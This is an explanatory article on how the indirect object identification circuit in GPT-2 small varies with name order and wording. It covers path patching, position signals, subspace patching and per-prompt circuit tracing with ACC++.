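# How the indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 small changes with name order, names and wording

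## What is the IOI circuit, and on which prompts was it found?

In indirect object identification (IOI), a sentence names two people, then repeats the name of the one giving something, and the task is to complete it with the name of the recipient. The usual example is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small, the smallest of the GPT-2 language models OpenAI released in 2019, correctly completes it with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads, the parts of the model that move information from one word to another.

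Their result is a circuit, meaning a subset of a model's components and connections that carries out some behaviour, or that researchers think does. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, call it the most studied circuit in any language model. The circuit's 26 heads came from experiments averaged over many prompts with different names, name orders and wording. So the published circuit describes what GPT-2 small does across that mixture, and the model could behave somewhat differently on any one prompt.

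In the example, the indirect object, "Mary", is labeled IO, and the subject, "John", is labeled S. The two mentions of "John" are S1 and S2, and the token right after S1, "went", is S1+1. The last token of the prompt, "to", is END, and the model predicts the next word from there.

### How GPT-2 small processes the sentence

GPT-2 small splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads (144 in total) followed by an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. Head 9.9 is head 9 in layer 9, with both numbers counted from zero.

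Each token has its own running vector, called the residual stream. It starts as the sum of a token vector and a position vector, and every head and MLP adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Any later layer can read what an earlier layer added, unless something in between removes it.

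An attention head does two jobs, and Elhage and colleagues stress that they are separable. One is choosing where to look. At the token where it is working, the head computes a query vector from the residual stream, and at that token and every earlier one it computes a key. The dot product of query and key gives each token a score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one. Anything that pushes attention off John therefore leaves more of it for Mary. The other job is moving information. The head computes a value vector at each token, adds the values up according to the weights, and writes the result into the residual stream where it is working. With x(s) for the residual stream at token s, A(d,s) for the weight on s when the head works at d, and W_V and W_O for the head's fixed value and output matrices:

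output at d = Σ_s A(d,s) · W_O W_V x(s)

An earlier head can influence a later head through the queries, keys or values that the later head computes.

After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at END into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The main measure in IOI research is the logit difference, which is the logit of IO minus the logit of S. A positive value means that the model gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one, and a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The measure compares only the two names, regardless of how much probability the model gives to words that aren't names.

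### Mean ablation and path patching

Wang and colleagues tested whether a head matters by replacing its output with its average output over a set of reference prompts and measuring the change in logit difference. This method is called mean ablation. Setting the output to zero gave them noisy results. Zero is also an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the head's usual output.

The choice of reference prompts determines what the replacement erases. Wang and colleagues used the same sentences with three unrelated names, as in Miller and colleagues' example, "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". No name repeats, so there is no single right answer. An average over such prompts doesn't carry the original prompt's names or the fact that one of them repeats, but it keeps whatever all the prompts share, such as the fact that a head is outputting a name.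 Averages over ordinary IOI prompts would have kept the information under test, because the second clause of every such prompt opens with a repeated name.

They also computed a separate average for each template (a fixed sentence with slots for the names, the place and the object). The ninth token may be a name in one template and a verb in another, and averaging across templates would have mixed the two. According to Miller and colleagues, each average used about seven reference prompts.

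Mean ablation changes everything downstream of a head at once. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, measures a single connection from a sending head to a receiver. The receiver can be the queries, keys or values of later heads, or the final residual stream itself. It takes four runs of the model:

1. Run the model on a three-name prompt and store all activations.
2. Run it on the matching IOI prompt and store those too.
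3. Run the IOI prompt again with every head frozen at its stored IOI output, except the sender, which gets its output from the three-name prompt. Recompute the MLPs, and record what would now arrive at the receiver.
4. Run the IOI prompt a last time, give the receiver the recorded input, let everything after it recompute, and measure the logit difference.

Because the other heads stay frozen in the third run, the sender's altered output cannot pass through them. A large fall in the logit difference means that the connection is important for the task. Each measurement is an average over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

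### The heads, class by class

The published circuit has seven classes of heads. The table lists them roughly in the order in which information passes through them.

| Class | Heads | Works at | Attends mainly to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | S1 |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | S1+1 | S1 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | S1+1 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | S2 |
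| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | IO |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | IO |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | END | varies: IO, S1 or S2 |

Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the output. They patched each head's direct path to the logits and found five heads that stood out. Patching three of them, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, sharply reduced the logit difference. These are the name movers, which put 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object on average and copy the name they attend to. To check the copying, the researchers passed name tokens through each head's weights. For the name movers, the same name was among the five top-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

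Patching the other two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, raised the logit difference. These negative name movers attend to names in the same way but lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that they make the model's predictions less confident, which would limit its loss when it is wrong. Removing both from the circuit raised its average logit difference to 4.07, above that of the full model.

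The name movers attend to Mary rather than John because of their queries at END. Patching into those queries identified the four S-inhibition heads. Cutting that connection shifted the name movers' attention from IO towards S1. The S-inhibition heads put about half of their attention on S2, and their output at END carries both the identity of the repeated name and the position where it first appeared.

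The word "John" at S2 does not by itself show that it is a repeat, so some earlier head has to add that information. Patching into the values that the S-inhibition heads read at S2 identified two pairs of heads. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend from the second "John" to the first, which makes them duplicate token heads. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend to the token after the first "John", as induction heads do. Elhage and colleagues had described this type of head a year earlier. When a token occurs again, an induction head attends to the token that followed it last time. To do this, it relies on a previous token head. In the example, heads 2.2 and 4.11 write information about "John" into the residual stream at "went", and the induction heads at the second "John" use that information to attend to "went".

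Induction heads normally help predict that a repeated token will be followed by the same token as before, which here would be "went". In the IOI circuit, their output points to the first "John" and signals that the name is repeated. Wang and colleagues did not work out how this happens inside the heads. They also added three weaker heads to the circuit, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, which have more diffuse attention and act through the keys of the S-inhibition heads rather than the values.

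Knocking out all three name movers at once surprisingly lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads, called backup name movers, took over the copying. This makes it harder to judge a head's importance by removing it. The researchers kept the eight strongest of these heads that belonged to no other class, using a 2% cut-off that they call arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like ordinary name movers. Of the rest, 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both, 11.2 favours the subject, and 9.7 attends to S2 and writes negatively.

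The circuit depends considerably more on some classes of heads than on others. When Wang and colleagues removed whole classes from the circuit, its average logit difference dropped to 0.24 without the S-inhibition heads, 0.60 without the duplicate token heads, 0.97 without the induction heads and 1.31 without the previous token heads.

All this is supposed to implement a simple rule:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
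2. Discard every name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

The duplicate token and induction heads supply the information needed for step 2, the S-inhibition heads do the discarding, and the name movers produce the output. This account covers only attention heads. The MLPs ran as normal in all of these experiments, and they also contribute to the task. When every MLP after the first layer was knocked out, the average logit difference fell to −1.1, meaning that on average the model gave the wrong name a higher logit.

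### The prompts

Wang and colleagues wrote 15 templates and used each in two name orders. A typical template is "Then, [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE]. [B] gave a [OBJECT] to", where A is the indirect object and B is the subject. In ABBA the indirect object comes first ("Mary and John … John … Mary"), and in BABA the subject comes first ("John and Mary … John … Mary"). The last letter, A, is the correct answer in both orders. Some later papers leave out that letter and write ABB and BAB.

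The names came from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects from a hand-made list of 20 common words. Each of these words is a single token in GPT-2's vocabulary, so the tokens of all prompts from one template line up, which the averaging requires. The 15 templates, two name orders and 9,900 ways of assigning two different names to the two roles give 297,000 combinations, not counting the choices of place and object.

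There are many prompts, but they cover a narrow range of English. All 15 templates introduce the two people side by side, joined by "and", and end in "to". The verb before the answer is a form of "give" in 13 templates and "said" in the other two, which describe an argument and have no place or object. Six templates begin with "Then,". The famous Mary and John sentence is not in the set; the nearest template starts with "After" instead of "When". No prompt repeats both names, a case in which the model does much worse.

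Most later work on the circuit kept to this kind of prompt. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), for example, Zhang, Geng and colleagues still generate their prompts from 15 template families in both name orders.

### What the headline numbers average over

Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small across 100,000 of these prompts. The model ranked the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time and gave it a mean probability of 49%. Zhang and colleagues found nearly the same accuracy on their own 100,000 prompts, where the model ranked the correct name higher on 99,116.

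The test of the circuit keeps each of the 26 heads at the one token position where it works and mean-ablates all other attention-head outputs, which are about 99% of the head-position pairs. The circuit's logit difference then averaged about 3.10, which is 0.46 below the full model's. Dividing the circuit's logit difference by the model's gives the usually quoted figure of 87% of the model's performance. Researchers call this kind of figure faithfulness, meaning how closely the circuit alone matches the full model. Zhang and colleagues got 95.6% for the same heads, with 128 reference prompts per template and a somewhat different formula.

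Either way, it is a ratio of two averages, each taken over every name, both orders and all 15 templates. A circuit that reached 150% of the model's score on half of the prompts and 24% on the other half would also score 87%, provided the model's scores were the same on both halves. Miller and colleagues computed the ratio for each prompt and found an interquartile range of up to 50 percentage points, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, where the model's logit difference must have been close to zero. They concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

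Two more results show that matching the model's average logit difference is weak evidence that a circuit behaves like the model. Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the negative name movers, the backup name movers or three diffuse heads. Its average logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, closer than the full circuit's. They kept the larger circuit because it stayed closer to the model when they removed further heads at random or by class, though a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal made the two logit differences differ by as much as 3.09. Zhang and colleagues split their prompts by whether the model was right, and found that the 26-head circuit made the same choice as the model on 99.5% of the prompts that the model answered correctly but on only 15.2% of the 884 that it got wrong, which were too rare to affect the average much.

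### Four ways in which a circuit can differ between prompts

If the average hides variation, it helps to be clear about what could be varying. "A different circuit" can mean at least four things.

The heads themselves may differ. Head 5.8, say, could contribute on one template and do nothing useful on another.

The circuit could also use the same heads on two prompts but connect them differently. For example, the S-inhibition heads might get their information about the repeated name mostly from the duplicate token heads on one prompt and mostly from the induction heads on the other, even if all of those heads are active on both.

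How much each head contributes may also change while the heads and connections stay the same. For example, head 9.9 might contribute most of the preference for "Mary" on one prompt, while 9.9 and 10.0 both contribute substantially on another. Whether this difference of degree counts as a different circuit depends on how large a change one requires.

Finally, the same connection may carry different information. An S-inhibition head can steer the name movers away from "John" by passing on either the name itself or the position where it first appeared. The two cases look identical on a diagram of heads and arrows.

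The 87% figure is mostly evidence about the choice of heads. Miller and colleagues point out that the faithfulness test kept or ablated whole heads, so a kept head could still send its output along connections that the published diagram leaves out. Path patching does test connections, but Wang and colleagues reported its results as an average over the mixture of prompts. Identifying the information sent along each connection requires a finer tool. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces one prompt at a time and records, for each connection, the small part of the sender's output that causes the receiving head to attend where it does.

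The share of a circuit that is reused from one input to another can vary greatly with the level of detail. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which covers several tasks and five models, the median share under one scoring method was 88.6% for circuits built from whole components and 3.9% for circuits built from single neurons.

Explaining a model by tracing a few prompts is likely to produce a list of attention heads. But the model can use the same heads on two prompts and still distinguish the giver from the receiver in different ways. The explanation may then fail on a prompt that only swaps the two names, without any sign of the problem in the traced examples.

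## How does the circuit keep track of which name came first?

The four S-inhibition heads output two signals about the repeated name. The token signal lowers the name movers' attention to that name wherever it appears. The position signal lowers their attention to the place where the repeated name first appeared, whatever name is there. Wang and colleagues separated the two signals in 2022, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) still describes the S-inhibition heads this way.

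Reversing the name order requires a different position signal but not a different token signal. The repeated name first appears in second place in ABBA ("Mary and John … John") and in first place in BABA ("John and Mary … John"). The token signal can be the same for both because John is the repeated name either way. The position signal has to reduce attention to the second name in ABBA and to the first name in BABA. In a BABA prompt, the ABBA position signal would reduce attention to Mary, the right answer. So the same four heads, attending to the same token, must send different content in the two orders.

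### Patching one signal at a time

To measure the two signals separately, Wang and colleagues ran the model on an IOI prompt but replaced the outputs of all four S-inhibition heads with their outputs on an altered version of the sentence, then let everything after those heads recompute as normal. They altered the sentence by replacing both names with random ones, swapping the first two names, making the indirect object the repeated name, or combining these changes. Together with the original, this gives six datasets, one for each combination of position signal (original or inverted) and token signal (original, random or inverted).

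The table shows what each dataset would contain for a prompt with the names "Mary, John … John", along with the average logit difference after patching. The formula column is explained below.

| Names in the altered sentence | Position signal | Token signal | Measured | Formula | Measured minus formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mary, John … John | original | original | 3.55 | 3.30 | 0.25 |
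| Anna, Paul … Paul | original | random | 2.45 | 2.31 | 0.14 |
| John, Mary … Mary | original | inverted | 1.77 | 1.32 | 0.45 |
| John, Mary … John | inverted | original | −0.99 | −1.32 | 0.33 |
| Paul, Anna … Paul | inverted | random | −1.96 | −2.31 | 0.35 |
| Mary, John … Mary | inverted | inverted | −3.16 | −3.30 | 0.14 |

The fourth row tests name order directly. The altered sentence has the same two names in the opposite order and repeats the same name, and its S-inhibition outputs make the model prefer "John" on average. When both signals are inverted, the result is almost the mirror image of the baseline, and the name movers attend to S1 and copy it.

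Wang and colleagues summarised the six numbers as a sum of two effects:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × token

Position is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the inverted one. Token is 1 for the original signal, 0 for random names and −1 for the inverted signal. The formula therefore gives 2.31 + 0.99 = 3.30 for the unaltered prompt, and the measured value is 3.55. With random names and the original position signal, the token term is zero, so the formula gives 2.31, compared with a measured 2.45. The largest error is for inverting only the token signal, where the formula gives 2.31 − 0.99 = 1.32 and the measured value is 1.77. In the three rows with an inverted position signal, the formula gives −1.32, −2.31 and −3.30, all lower than the measured values.

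The formula is too low in every cell because it has no constant term. The average shortfall is 0.28, or about 8% of the baseline (Wang and colleagues give 7%). An ordinary least-squares fit to the six numbers gives the same two coefficients plus a constant of 0.28, which reduces the average error to 0.10. A positive constant means the model slightly favours the right name whatever the S-inhibition heads send, perhaps because the rest of the model is still processing the unaltered sentence.

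The two effects are nearly additive. Inverting the position signal lowers the logit difference by 4.54, 4.41 or 4.93, depending on the token signal, while inverting the token signal lowers it by 1.78 or 2.17. The position signal therefore has more than twice the effect of the token signal. But these are averages over names, templates and both name orders, so they don't show whether the position signal is equally strong on ABBA and BABA prompts, or whether the effects are additive on any single prompt.

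The position signal comes from the duplicate token and induction heads. When Wang and colleagues patched those heads' outputs from sentences with an altered position signal, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as it did when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Patching from sentences with a different repeated name in the same place had less than 8% of that effect. The token signal probably comes from the word at S2 itself, which the S-inhibition heads attend to directly.

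### Distance, or first and second?

"Position" could mean S1's absolute place in the text, its distance from S2, or whether S1 is the first or second name. Swapping the names changes all three at once, so the six datasets cannot be used to distinguish between them.

Wang and colleagues ruled out absolute position by patching in the outputs of the S-inhibition heads from sentences with longer prefixes. The longer prefixes moved every name later in the text but kept the distance between S1 and S2 the same. The logit difference barely changed, from 3.56 before patching to 3.57 after. They expected most of the signal to be about the relative position of S1 and S2, but did not work out the details.

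In the Mary and John sentence, the distance between the two "John"s would be enough to distinguish the two orders. Counting the comma as a token, the second "John" is token 10. The first "John" is token 4 in ABBA, a gap of 6, and token 2 in BABA, a gap of 8. This doesn't work across templates, though. One of Wang and colleagues' templates produces sentences such as "When John and Mary got a drink at the store, John …", where the gap is 10 in BABA order and 8 in ABBA order. A gap of 8 can therefore go with either the first or the second name, depending on the template. The name movers could still use the gap to locate S1, but only in combination with the location of S2.

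Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, found evidence against the distance explanation. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing. Kissane and colleagues deleted the features of GPT-2 small's layer 5 attention output one at a time on IOI prompts, and three of these deletions notably lowered the logit difference. The three deleted features all seemed to respond to a repeated word that had earlier appeared just before or after "and".

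They then tested this idea without the autoencoder. They replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at S2, where the induction heads work, with outputs from prompts that had different names and extra text both at the start and between S1 and S2. They preserved only whether the repeated name stood before or after "and". The model kept 93% of its logit difference, relative to setting those outputs to zero. When they instead changed only the word "and" to "alongside", it kept 43%.

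The first result is strong evidence that the gap in tokens hardly matters. The second shows that the signal depends partly on the word "and", but Kissane and colleagues' hypothesis that "and" alone determines it seems too strong, since 43% of the signal survives. The word may matter because, in the published attention patterns, induction heads attend to the token after S1, which is "and" in BABA and "went" in ABBA. All 15 of Wang and colleagues' templates join the names with "and", so the first name in those prompts is always the one before "and".

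### One direction for name order

Once the S-inhibition heads have written to END, how is the order stored there? Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, looked at the residual stream at END after layer 8, which is after the S-inhibition heads and before the name movers. They paired each prompt with its twin in the other order (they write ABB and BAB), with the same names and wording. Then they ran one prompt and gave it the other's value along a single direction v, a vector of length one:

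patched activation = original activation + (p_other − p_original) · v

Here p is the activation's dot product with v. Everything at right angles to v stays as it was.

They chose the direction in two ways. One was to compute the gradient of the name movers' attention scores, which is the direction that most strongly shifts their attention between the two names. The other was distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find a direction whose patch most affects the model's final answer, without assuming which heads are involved. They also ran this search inside the layer 8 MLP, which lies on the same route but contributed little to IOI in Wang and colleagues' experiments. They tested the trained directions on names, places, objects and a template that were not used in training.

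The table gives the percentage by which each patch lowered the logit difference. Above 100%, the patched prompts on average favour the wrong name.

| Patch | Fall in logit difference | Model predicts the subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, searched direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, gradient direction | 111.5% | 45.1% |
| Whole layer 8 MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
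| Layer 8 MLP, searched direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, minus its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |

In Wang and colleagues' fourth dataset, the fall from 3.55 to −0.99 is 128%, close to the 123.6% for the whole residual stream despite the different prompts. The four S-inhibition heads therefore seem to supply nearly all the information about name order that is available at END by this point. Most of that information lies along one direction in the 768-dimensional space, since the gradient direction alone has about nine tenths of the effect of the whole vector. ABB and BAB prompts have values towards opposite ends of that direction.

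Replacing only the searched direction has a larger effect than replacing the whole vector, which is a reason for caution. Replacing the whole vector gives the model everything the other prompt has at that point, so any fall beyond 123.6% is more than the other prompt's full state produces. When Makelov and colleagues let the search use 100 dimensions instead of one, the fall reached 190%.

### A direction that the model doesn't normally use

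Makelov and colleagues base their main warning on the MLP results. Patching the whole MLP slightly helped the model, but patching one direction inside it removed almost half of the logit difference.

They explain this with a toy network. It takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs 2 times the second plus the third, which is just x. The first value varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second is connected but dormant, because it is always zero. If we run the network on 1 and patch in the value from an input of 5 along the direction that combines the first two hidden values equally, the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the output the network gives for an input of 5, but the patch produces it through the second value, which the network never normally uses. The third value, which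 normally carries the input, does not change.

The layer 8 MLP has 3,072 hidden activations and writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on its output. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction they had found by searching that lay in those dimensions, the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. That part can't affect the output by itself, so it contributed by making the patch large enough to activate the rest of the direction. They could even find a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

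The residual stream directions do much better in a similar test. Without the part that the three name movers' queries cannot read, the searched direction still lowers the logit difference by 127.5%. This test is somewhat weaker than the one for the MLP, because other late heads might read the removed part. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP could contain two position signals that normally cancel out, but they consider this unlikely, partly because of the result with random weights.

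### Order, subject and indirect object as separate attributes

A year later, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, tested whether the circuit's activations can be split into order, subject and indirect object. For an ABB prompt with Mary as indirect object and John as subject, their approximation is:

activation ≈ overall average + io(Mary) + s(John) + pos(ABB)

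Each term is the average activation over prompts that share that value, minus the overall average. Changing the name order in an activation then means subtracting pos(ABB) and adding pos(BAB). Researchers made such edits at several stages of the circuit and compared the model's predictions with those it made when given real activations from the changed prompt. The predictions agreed more than 80% of the time. This is weaker evidence for the subject's name, because leaving the activation unedited often gave almost as much agreement.

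The formula uses the same pos term for all names. If the circuit had separate codes for "John in second place" and "Paul in second place", the position signal would depend on the names as well as their order. Makelov and colleagues allowed for this by fitting a separate vector for each name in each order, and got almost the same approximation. Describing the prompts by their first, second and third names, without the roles, worked badly.

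They also used the split to examine how the name movers choose between the names. Head 10.0 separates Mary from John through an interaction between order information in the query at END and order information in the keys at the two names. The name terms do not help it choose, because the subject term lowers its attention to John and the indirect object term lowers its attention to Mary. In heads 9.6 and 9.9, the indirect object term does not lower attention to Mary. These heads run one layer earlier and write "Mary" at END, where head 10.0 reads it. So the token signal's weight in Wang and colleagues' formula is an average over name movers that use the signal differently.

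The heads that supply the position signal differ too. Makelov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on each head and found that the duplicate token heads in layer 0 had almost only features for the subject's name, while head 3.0 also had features for position. Induction heads 5.5 and 5.8 had features active when the indirect object came first, and head 6.9 had features for which name came second. This evidence is correlational because it comes from observing when the features are active, not from changing them. But if it is right, 5.5 and 5.8 send an active signal on ABBA prompts that is missing on BABA prompts, which would fit Franco and colleagues' finding that circuits traced on single prompts group by name order.

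## Do prompts with different name order or wording get different circuits?

GPT-2 small appears to use one kind of circuit for ABBA prompts and another for BABA prompts, with no such split between wordings. Franco and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each of 3,000 prompts and grouped the circuits by similarity. The circuits formed one cluster for each name order, with no clear structure by wording within either cluster. The two clusters are clearest when the comparison includes the information heads receive from each other, rather than only which heads take part.

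Wang and colleagues averaged their path patching results over many prompts, so the results could not show such groups. Franco and colleagues' method, ACC++, needs only one ordinary run of the model on one prompt, with no second prompt to patch from. It takes five to ten seconds per prompt on GPT-2 small. ACC stands for "attention-causal communication", and ACC++ improves on an earlier method.

### How ACC++ traces a single prompt

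ACC++ explains why a head attends where it does, then does the same for the heads that influenced it:

1. Choose a head, the token where it is working and a token that it attends to.
2. Split the residual stream at the first of these tokens into the outputs of all earlier components: the embedding, the heads and the MLPs.
3. Split each of these outputs into pieces, one for each direction that the head reads.
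4. Score each piece by how much it contributes to the attention on the chosen token.
5. Remove pieces, highest score first, until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed pieces are the signals.
6. Do the same for the keys of the tokens that the head could attend to. Then go back to step 1 for each head that sent a signal, until no heads are left to explain.

Step 2 is exact, because the residual stream is a sum of component outputs. Step 3 relies on the head's query-key matrix Ω, the product of its query and key weights. With x_d for the residual stream where the head is working and x_s for the residual stream at the token it attends to, the attention score is x_d · Ω x_s, which the model scales and then passes to the softmax. In GPT-2 small, Ω has 768 rows and columns but a rank of only 64, because queries and keys have 64 dimensions. A singular value decomposition rewrites it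 as 64 separate channels:

score(d, s) = Σ_k σ_k · (x_d · u_k) · (v_k · x_s)

The singular vectors u_k and v_k are unit vectors, and σ_k is the strength of channel k. If the residual stream projects strongly onto u_k at END and onto v_k at "Mary", with the same sign, channel k raises END's attention to "Mary". A piece is the part of one component's output that lies along one of these directions. Head 9.9 has 118 earlier components (the embedding, plus twelve heads and an MLP in each of nine layers), so it has 118 × 64 = 7,552 candidate pieces on the query side.

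The pieces add up to the same score whichever set of perpendicular directions we use to divide the space the head reads. Singular vectors are a good choice only if they match features, meaning directions that stand for something recognisable. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) supports this match with theorems, a toy model and tests in GPT-2 and Pythia, another family of language models. According to the paper, the match is surprising because singular vectors are at right angles to each other, so they can match several features only if those features are nearly at right angles too. The argument assumes that features are directions and that activations are sums of them.

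The scoring in step 4 has to take account of the softmax, which makes tokens compete for attention. ACC++ uses integrated gradients, a general method for dividing an output among the inputs that produced it. It multiplies all the attention scores by a number t, raises t from 0 to 1, and adds up each piece's effect along the way:

credit of piece i = ∫₀¹ p_s(t) · (c_is − Σ_j c_ij · p_j(t)) dt

Here c_ij is the amount piece i adds to the score of token j, and p_j(t) is the attention on token j when all scores are multiplied by t. The bracket compares what piece i adds to the chosen token's score with the attention-weighted average of what it adds to all tokens' scores.

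For an invented example, suppose a head working at "gave" in "Mary and John gave" has just three pieces behind its scores:

| Piece | Mary | and | John | gave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Total score | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The softmax puts 0.76 of the attention on "Mary". Piece B gets no credit because it raises every score equally, which has no effect on the weights. Piece C does not change Mary's score, but it gets a credit of 0.05 for lowering John's. Piece A gets 0.45. The credits add up to about 0.5, the difference between 0.76 and the 0.25 that "Mary" would get if all four scores were equal.

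The threshold in step 5 is 2.5 divided by the number of tokens the head can attend to. With four tokens, it is 0.63. Removing A lowers the attention on "Mary" to 0.30, so ACC++ stops there and A is the only signal. At the end of the 14-token Mary and John sentence, the threshold is 0.18. A name mover with 0.59 of its attention on "Mary" would have to lose over two thirds of that to fall below the threshold. The credits stay fixed during the removals. Franco and colleagues tried recomputing them after each one, but got worse circuits.

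Removing a piece on the key side means removing what a component writes along v_k at every token the head could attend to, not just at the chosen token. Otherwise the calculation would leave out how tokens compete for the head's attention.

The trace starts from the components that directly raise the logit of the right answer and works backwards. Each signal becomes an edge from the component that wrote it to the head whose attention it influenced.

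### What the traced circuits contain

For IOI in GPT-2 small, the traced circuits have 85 nodes and 154 edges on average. The earlier method, ACC, gave 205 nodes and 639 edges. ACC selected components and directions separately, which made its signals less specific. It also used a linear approximation of attention, which included components that the attention did not depend on.

Each of these 85 nodes is a component at particular tokens, so a head that attends from END to S2 and also from S2 to S1 counts as two nodes, and the MLPs have nodes as well. The total therefore can't be compared with the 26 heads of the published circuit.

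Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, which keeps whatever the reference prompts share. ACC++ has no reference prompts and removes a piece entirely, so its circuits can include signals that are the same on every IOI prompt. This probably makes the circuits larger and more alike than if they contained only what distinguishes one IOI prompt from another.

Another difference is that the edges explain only where heads attend. If head 8.6 attends to the second "John" and writes information about it at END, ACC++ traces why the head attended to that "John", but does not separately trace how the information it copied got there. According to Wang and colleagues, the main duplicate token and induction heads influence the S-inhibition heads through this copied information (the values). The duplicate token and induction heads can still appear in an ACC++ circuit if their output also affects where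 some later head attends, but part of their contribution may be missing.

The signals affect the model's answers as well as its attention. When Franco and colleagues removed selected signals from the residual stream, IOI performance changed substantially, while removing random signals had a much weaker effect. The edits were small, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 between the residual stream before and after, so the effect is unlikely to come from pushing the model into a state it never normally reaches. The circuits also overlapped heavily with those found by path patching and several automated methods.

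### Measuring how much two circuits differ

To compare prompts, Franco and colleagues used 15 wordings that follow Wang and colleagues' templates. They wrote 100 prompts for each wording in each of the two name orders, 3,000 in total, and traced only those that GPT-2 small answered correctly. The model gets about 99% of such prompts right, so this excludes few of them, but the clusters describe only correct answers.

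The researchers then turned each circuit into a set and computed the Jaccard distance between every two sets:

distance(A, B) = 1 − (number of items in both A and B) / (number of items in A or B or both)

The distance is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with nothing in common. It depends on what counts as an item, and Franco and colleagues tried three levels of description:

- **Nodes.** An item is a head or an MLP, and GPT-2 small has 144 + 12 = 156 of them. Unlike the 85 nodes above, these items do not include token positions.
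- **Edges.** An item is a connection from a component to a head in a later layer. There are 66 ways to choose an earlier and a later layer, 13 possible senders in the earlier one and 12 possible receivers in the later one, which gives 10,296 possible edges.
- **Edges with singular vectors.** An item is an edge together with one of the 64 directions that the receiving head reads. This gives 658,944 possible pairs, of which a typical prompt uses a few hundred.

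Two prompts can be identical at the first level and very different at the last. Suppose that both circuits contain only heads 3.0, 5.5, 8.6 and 9.9, with these invented connections:

| Connection | Direction on prompt 1 | Direction on prompt 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.0 → 8.6 | 4 | 4 |
| 5.5 → 8.6 | 7 | 9 |
| 8.6 → 9.9 | 2 | 5 |
| 3.0 → 9.9 | 1 | no connection |
| 5.5 → 9.9 | no connection | 1 |

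The prompts use the same four heads, so the node distance is 1 − 4/4 = 0. They share three of the five edges, so the edge distance is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. When directions count too, each prompt has four edge-direction pairs, and only the pair in the first row matches. The prompts therefore share one of seven distinct pairs, and the distance is 1 − 1/7 ≈ 0.86. The two circuits would appear identical to a researcher who listed only the heads, but almost entirely different if the researcher listed edges with directions.

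Finer descriptions usually give larger distances, even between two prompts that differ only in their names, so a large distance at the finest level is weak evidence of a different mechanism. It would be stronger evidence if prompts with the same name order were closer to each other than to prompts with the other order.

Jaccard distance also ignores the strength and sign of a signal. Suppose head 8.6 writes a large positive amount along some direction on ABBA prompts and a large negative amount on BABA prompts. If ACC++ selects that signal both times, it counts as shared even though its sign is reversed. Makelov and colleagues' direction for name order behaves like this, and the signals entering head 9.9 differ similarly between the two orders. The distances may therefore understate how much name order matters.

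They can also overstate a difference. When a piece of information lies between two singular vectors, it might be just strong enough for one of them to be selected on one prompt and the other on the next. The two prompts would then seem to use different signals, although little has changed. This should happen less often if singular vectors match features as well as *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* suggests.

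### One cluster for each name order

Franco and colleagues grouped the circuits by average-linkage clustering. Every prompt starts as its own cluster, and the procedure repeatedly merges the two clusters whose members are closest on average, until all the prompts form a single tree. The procedure uses only the distances, not name order or wording.

In GPT-2 small, the clustering tree has an ABBA branch and a BABA branch, with the wordings mixed within each. The match between branches and name orders is evidence that different name orders get different circuits, because the clustering procedure was not given the name orders. Having two branches would mean little on its own, since clustering always produces branches, even from random data.

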